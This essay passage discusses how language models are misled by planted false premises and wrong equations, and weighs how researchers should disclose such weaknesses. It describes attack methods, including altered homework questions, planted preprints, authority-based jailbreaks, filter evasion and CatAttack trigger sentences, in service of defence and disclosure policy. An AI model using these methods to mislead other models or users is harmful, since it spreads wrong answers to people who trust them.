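| A mistyped count in the bakery's own stock database | Helps only if the figure is implausible | Doesn't help, because the database is normally reliable |

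The homework website shows why source checks can be difficult even when there is an attacker. Its operator sends the altered question through the same connection as an unaltered one, so the developer sees a single message from a legitimate customer. The developer could detect a change if the student's device signed her question with a cryptographic key, but the operator runs the service and would have to agree to this.

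Source checks also raise false alarms. A system that distrusts unknown sites would reject the correct price of a small bakery's rolls if only the bakery's own website listed it. But a system that trusted anything resembling a research paper would have been misled in the planted-disease experiment, where false claims gained credibility by appearing in preprints.

The two checks could work well together. When half of the questions had false premises, 75 per cent of the probe's challenges were justified, but only 25 per cent would be if a tenth of the questions did. A service could therefore use a text's origin to decide how strictly to check its content, and accept more false challenges where false statements are common. This would mainly protect against suspicious outsiders, though, and an honest user's own statements might be checked too little.

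Neither check can do much about a plausible mistake in a trusted record. If the bakery's database lists 110 rolls when there are 120 on the shelves, the model has nothing to multiply and no reason to doubt the source. It could compare the count with the day's baking and sales records if it had them, but otherwise someone would have to count the rolls.

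## How researchers justify publishing these weaknesses

None of the remedies removes the weakness completely, so researchers have to decide what to publish while models are still vulnerable. Many explain their decision in an ethics statement, a short passage near the end of a paper about the harm that the work could do. Feng and colleagues accept in theirs that wrong statements give malicious users new ways to attack models, but point out that honest users also include errors without knowing it. They argue that understanding these unintended mistakes is therefore "even more important", and present their full results to raise awareness and make models more reliable.

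### From honest mistakes to full publication

Feng and colleagues' experiments support part of the claim about attackers, since wrong equations lowered every model's accuracy. But an attacker also needs a way to reach other people, such as the homework website, and they don't describe one. The idea isn't entirely new, as they cite work on using misinformation to attack question-answering systems in 2021 and automated fact-checkers in 2022. That earlier work helps the case for publishing, because attackers could already learn the basic method from it, but the ethics statement doesn't mention it.

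The researchers rely on two papers about mathematics teaching for their claim about honest users, neither of which shows how often learners' errors reach a model. Unintended mistakes probably outnumber attacks, but nobody has compared the harm each causes.

Whether researchers should publish a weakness depends on how much the details help people who repair models and how much they help attackers. Feng and colleagues compare two problems to decide which deserves more study, not what to publish. Even if unintended mistakes do matter more, that doesn't mean researchers should publish everything they know about them.

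The researchers could have justified publication with two points from their own paper. They published the weakness together with a repair that worked well on planted equations of this kind. They also made the equations by simple random changes, so an attacker could write similar ones in a few minutes without the researchers' data. Instead, they write that understanding how models handle mistakes "ensures" that models will avoid being misled. This claim is too strong, because developers still have to act on that understanding.

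Feng and colleagues don't estimate how many additional attacks their publication might lead to. They don't mention contacting Meta, Alibaba, Mistral AI or OpenAI, whose models they tested. They also don't discuss a staged release, in which researchers publish a summary first and the details later. Their code and data are public.

The researchers were probably right to publish anyway, because random mistakes give an attacker so little help. But their five-sentence justification could also accompany a large collection of errors found by deliberate search, and publishing that collection in full would be much harder to defend. The justification is therefore not a sufficient reason for either release.

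### Statements in related papers

Peng and colleagues set out to design an attack, and the main text of their paper has no ethics section. In a section on limitations, they warn that the attack could accidentally produce harmful or offensive text, and suggest that future safeguards should reduce this risk "while maintaining the effectiveness of the attack method". They don't discuss there the harm of a successful attack, which is that somebody trusts a wrong solution. They published their code and prompts without an effective repair. The only remedy they tried, an instruction to review the reasoning before answering, lowered the success rate of the coherent false solution by less than two percentage points in 12 of 16 tests, and by eight points at best.

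The paper does cover the treatment of participants, a more traditional ethical matter. The 20 students who judged the solutions earned $15 for about half an hour's work. In *Thorny Roses*, Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023) criticise ethical review in general for concentrating on research participants and neglecting the effects of research on society.

Anagnostidis and Bulian (2024), in *How Susceptible are LLMs to Influence in Prompts?*, had one model recommend answers to another and found that the second model often followed even badly argued recommendations. In a three-sentence ethics statement, they note that language models have productive and destructive uses, and hope that their work will lead to better defences. They also found that recommendations had more influence when they sounded more confident or authoritative. In the discussion section, they raise the more specific risk that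 this might help somebody "jailbreak" a model (get it to break its safety rules).

In the paper's next section, a reproducibility statement, Anagnostidis and Bulian explain that they have printed every prompt in full. They don't discuss how to weigh the risk they have just described against other researchers' need for the prompts to check the results. They may have had little to withhold, since the prompts were simple and the effect of authority was small.

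*Reasoning Hijacking* (2026) is more specific about misuse. The researchers call their work dual-use and say their attack could help harmful messages get past the models that filter spam and abusive comments. To make misuse harder, they report results in aggregate, print few examples, redact sensitive details and emphasise ways to detect the attack. These precautions are sensible, but a skilled attacker could probably still rebuild the method from the paper's description. Their discussion of the risks doesn't mention warning the companies that run such filters.

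In software security, by contrast, *ChainAgent* (2026) presents a tool that finds ways to combine weaknesses in web applications into a serious attack. The researchers privately contacted each application's maintainers, suggested fixes, and waited at least 90 days before disclosing the new flaws. They also decided not to release the tool's source code.

The table compares what the researchers wrote in their ethics statements or the nearest equivalent.

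| Paper | Possible misuse | Limits on the release | Contact with developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Injecting errors into a model's input | None | Not mentioned |
| Peng and colleagues | None, only accidental harmful or offensive text | None | Not mentioned |
| Anagnostidis and Bulian | Getting round a model's safety rules | None | Not mentioned |
| *Reasoning Hijacking* | Getting harmful text past filters | Few examples, sensitive details redacted | Not mentioned |
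| *ChainAgent* | Taking control of web applications or stealing data | No source code, delay of at least 90 days | Yes |

None of these passages includes an estimate of the additional attacks that publication might cause. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a review of how researchers study security, recommends that a paper give the date on which the researchers reported a weakness, so that readers can judge whether publication came before the repair. It also warns that a committee's approval is not an ethical argument, because an approval records a decision without the reasons. By these standards, Feng and colleagues do fairly well on reasons, since they at least offer some, but they give no timeline.

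### What researchers do about misuse

Short statements like these may reflect how little attention the field gives to misuse. Kaffee and colleagues surveyed people who work on language technology in the spring of 2022. Of the 48 who finished, 77 per cent considered dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46 per cent thought about it often or always. When asked how they prevented misuse, the largest group (31.8 per cent) said they did nothing. Another 22.7 per cent chose tasks they thought would be hard to misuse. Only 37.5 per cent felt positive about their institutions' support.

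These figures are rough. Another 208 people started the survey but didn't finish, and people interested in the subject were probably more likely to continue. If so, the average researcher thinks about misuse even less than the respondents do. Not everyone who finished was sympathetic, though, and one commented, "Please don't ruin science." Nearly all respondents worked in Europe or North America, and they answered before ChatGPT brought language models to the general public.

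Respondents mostly considered misuse when choosing a project or writing it up, and less often after submitting the paper. Kaffee and colleagues think this is a mistake, because potential harms are often easier to identify once the code or data exists. Feng and colleagues, for example, could only judge how useful their equations would be to an attacker after creating them.

According to Kaffee and colleagues, the checklists of ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to major language-technology conferences, and NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, didn't cover dual use in 2023, though that may have changed since. Kaffee and colleagues proposed adding eight questions. Five ask about the intended use of the work and whether others could use it for surveillance, military purposes, oppression or manipulation. The other three ask whether the researchers used available resources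 to limit misuse, had training that covered it, and got approval from an ethics board.

The question about manipulation, which includes spreading disinformation, is the closest to error injection. But the checklist doesn't cover whether the work could help somebody make a model give wrong answers, whether the affected developers know about it, or whether researchers could delay part of the release. A researcher could also answer yes to all three questions about prevention without having a good reason to publish. Kaffee and colleagues accept that a checklist can only start a discussion.

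They define dual use as the malicious reuse of work developed without harmful intent, and deliberately exclude unintended harm. A review that used only this definition would tend to favour secrecy, because it would consider the attackers who might benefit from a collection of wrong equations but not the students who would benefit from a repair. Feng and colleagues have the opposite bias, emphasising the students and saying little about how much attackers would gain.

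### How far the comparison with software bugs holds

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) argues that AI researchers have borrowed ideas about publication from software security without checking that those ideas fit AI. When OpenAI delayed the release of its text-generating model GPT-2 in 2019 because of possible misuse, it called the policy an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a security term. Critics also compared the delay to security practice. Two master's students built and published their own version of GPT-2, and one of them pointed out that security researchers often wait only about a month before disclosing a flaw.

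A short delay before publication makes sense for software flaws because the developer can often write a patch within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely and reaches many users automatically. Attackers may also find the flaw themselves, so secrecy offers limited protection. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a method that a researcher published in 2003 for working out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only simple and complete defence was to give up master keys, which would have meant changing the locks by hand.

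A model's tendency to accept false statements has something in common with both. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can update it for every user at once, but nobody can recall downloaded copies of an open-weight model. As with master keys, the weakness comes from a useful feature, in this case the model's tendency to work with what users tell it.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that, for a significant share of AI research, publication does more to help misuse than to prevent it. Their main reason is that misuse of AI often exploits social habits, which are hard to change. In one of their examples, criminals faked a chief executive's voice by phone, and the fraud worked because people normally recognise each other by voice. This reason is less convincing when the weakness is in the model, because a developer can retrain a model more easily than the public can stop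 trusting voices.

Coordinated disclosure fits less well. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) describes how it developed in software security over 30 years, along with the CVE system, which gives each publicly known vulnerability a standard identifier. The paper finds few precedents for handling flaws in machine-learning models this way and proposes a parallel system. *FLARE-AI* (2026) reports the same lack of precedent and adds that coordination is especially difficult when one flaw affects several AI systems.

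*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes centres that would pass on reports by subject, so Meta, for example, could subscribe to every report about Llama 3.3. This would get reports to the right companies, but the companies still wouldn't know what to repair. A report from Feng and colleagues would have gone to four developers, who would have found no faulty line of code to correct. Many other developers, whose models probably have the same weakness, would have received nothing unless they also subscribed to a more general subject.

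Promptfoo's *Cat-Triggered Reasoning Error*, an entry about CatAttack's added sentences, shows how awkward it can be to record this kind of failure as a vulnerability. Promptfoo notes that the entry's identifier is its own and not an official CVE identifier. It leaves the severity unrated and suggests general measures, such as better training data and filters for suspicious input, instead of a patch.

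In its entry, Promptfoo warns of severe consequences in finance, medicine and law, although even the most effective single added sentence had only a small effect on DeepSeek R1's accuracy. It describes the affected systems as vulnerable to prompt injection, but the added sentences contain no command. It lists o1 and o3-mini among the models evaluated, though Rajeev and colleagues reported only the length of those models' answers. A reader who skims the entry could easily mistake a small, unconfirmed loss of accuracy for an established security flaw.

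The entry is still useful because it helps engineers who test models find the result. But it also links to a public collection of the added sentences, which someone who wants to mislead a model can find just as easily.

### A test for publication

A publication decision can be set out as a comparison between two harms. On one side is the harm that publication prevents by bringing a repair forward, and on the other is the harm from the attacks that it adds before the repair:

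Net benefit = monthly harm × share that the repair prevents × months gained − monthly harm from added attacks × months until the repair

The monthly harm covers accidents as well as attacks that would happen without publication. The added harm covers only attacks, because reading a paper about arithmetic mistakes doesn't lead anyone to make more of them. This distinction is the step missing from Feng and colleagues' argument. Unintended mistakes are a reason to publish if publication leads to an earlier repair, because the repair helps everyone who makes them.

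Shevlane and Dafoe designed their framework to assess misuse and left out most benefits of publication unrelated to security, but they stress that those benefits can outweigh a loss of security. In an appendix, they suggest that the framework could also apply to accidents. The main defence would then be to fix the technology itself, and researchers could delay publication until it was fixed.

In the invented example of expected harm, accidents cause 20,000 units of harm a month and each successful attack causes 250. Suppose a repair would prevent half of the harm from accidents, and publication brings the repair forward by three months. Publication then prevents 20,000 × 0.5 × 3 = 30,000 units of harm. If developers need six months to make the repair, publication is worthwhile as long as it adds fewer than 20 successful attacks a month during that time, or 5,000 units of harm a month.

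### Three possible releases

The next table applies the test to three things researchers might publish. The numbers are again invented, and the repair takes six months in each case.

| Release | Months gained | Harm prevented | Added successful attacks a month | Harm from added attacks | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate results | 1 | 10,000 | 1 | 1,500 | 8,500 |
| Test set of ordinary mistakes | 3 | 30,000 | 4 | 6,000 | 24,000 |
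| Search tool with working triggers | 4 | 40,000 | 60 | 90,000 | −50,000 |

Developers learn about the problem from aggregate results, such as each model's average accuracy, but each developer still has to build a test before working on a fix. Attackers learn little from these results beyond which models are easiest to mislead.

Developers can immediately use a test set of ordinary mistakes to measure and train their models. It helps attackers only slightly, since they can write wrong equations themselves. A list of which mistakes misled which model would help attackers more, because they would have less searching to do. Researchers could therefore publish the questions and give the detailed results only to developers.

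An automated search tool helps developers check whether a repair survives a new search, but it also helps attackers who could never have built the tool. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication matters most to attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who can use a result but couldn't discover it themselves. Almost nobody is in this zone for a wrong equation, because anyone who can use one can also make one up. For a search tool, the zone includes everyone who can run a program but can't design a search. Attackers need even less skill to use a trigger that already works, because they only have to copy it.

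Researchers should also compare the releases with each other. If the tool added only 20 successful attacks a month, it would prevent 40,000 units of harm and cause 30,000, for a net benefit of 10,000. Releasing the test set alone would still be better, because its net benefit is 24,000.

The number of added attacks is the weakest part of the calculation. It could be close to zero even for a search tool, since attackers who can plant text have easier methods and there are no known confirmed losses from a planted reasoning step. The tool would then pass easily. But wrongly withholding a tool is easier to correct than wrongly publishing it, because researchers can release a withheld tool later but can't take back a published one.

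### Openness and restraint

Supporters of openness can argue that ordinary use already reveals the weakness. A student who types 8 × 15 = 110 and gets the answer 40 has found it without reading a paper, and an attacker could do the same, so publication adds few attacks. This argument is strong for ordinary mistakes but much weaker for errors found by deliberate search, because people don't come across the most damaging input by accident.

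The students who rebuilt GPT-2 similarly argued that partial publication is futile because a malicious actor could easily do what they did. Shevlane and Dafoe answer that many people can rebuild something from a research paper, but few could have had the original idea. They add that researchers should consider all potential attackers, not only the most skilled. They also reject the excuse that another group would soon publish the same result, since every group could make the same excuse. They advise researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

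Another argument for openness is that many developers have to make the repair. Private reports to four companies would leave out hundreds of smaller ones, as well as anyone who adapts an open-weight model. A public paper reaches all of them, which should increase the number of months gained. Researchers could still warn the largest developers first and publish a few months later. That would protect most users with little downside if those developers could make the repair in time. If they couldn't, the delay would only keep everyone else uninformed for longer.

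The lack of a quick patch is also the best argument for restraint. A model may need retraining, and even that may fix only ordinary mistakes. Attackers could keep using errors found by search after developers had announced a repair, so the harm from added attacks would continue for longer than the six months assumed in the test. If it continued for 24 months, publishing the test set in the invented example would still be worthwhile, but its net benefit would fall from 24,000 units to 6,000. The loss from publishing the search tool would grow from 50,000 units to 320,000.

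But researchers who wait for a complete fix before publishing may wait for years, while honest users keep getting wrong answers without warning. Some of those users could protect themselves immediately if they knew about the weakness. The student, for instance, could check her product on a calculator. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that leaving users to decide for themselves is little help when no good solution exists. A patient can't check a diagnosis as easily as the student can check her product. The value of a public warning therefore depends on who is likely to need it.

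Tools strengthen the case for restraint because they make attacks easier, and even tools built for defence can do this. Shevlane and Dafoe describe Grover, a model that researchers at the University of Washington built to write fake news so that they could study and detect it. After their detection program removed the articles it recognised, the remaining ones were harder to detect. Shevlane and Dafoe count this as a reason not to make the detection program freely available.

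Developers need search tools too, but researchers could meet much of this need by sharing a tool privately. The Grover team did something similar for several months, when other researchers had to email them to get the larger version of the model. Kaffee and colleagues point out that limits on access can also obstruct legitimate work. A student who wanted to test a small open-weight model might not get a search tool that a large company probably would. Someone would also have to decide who counts as a developer, and anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can reasonably claim to be one.
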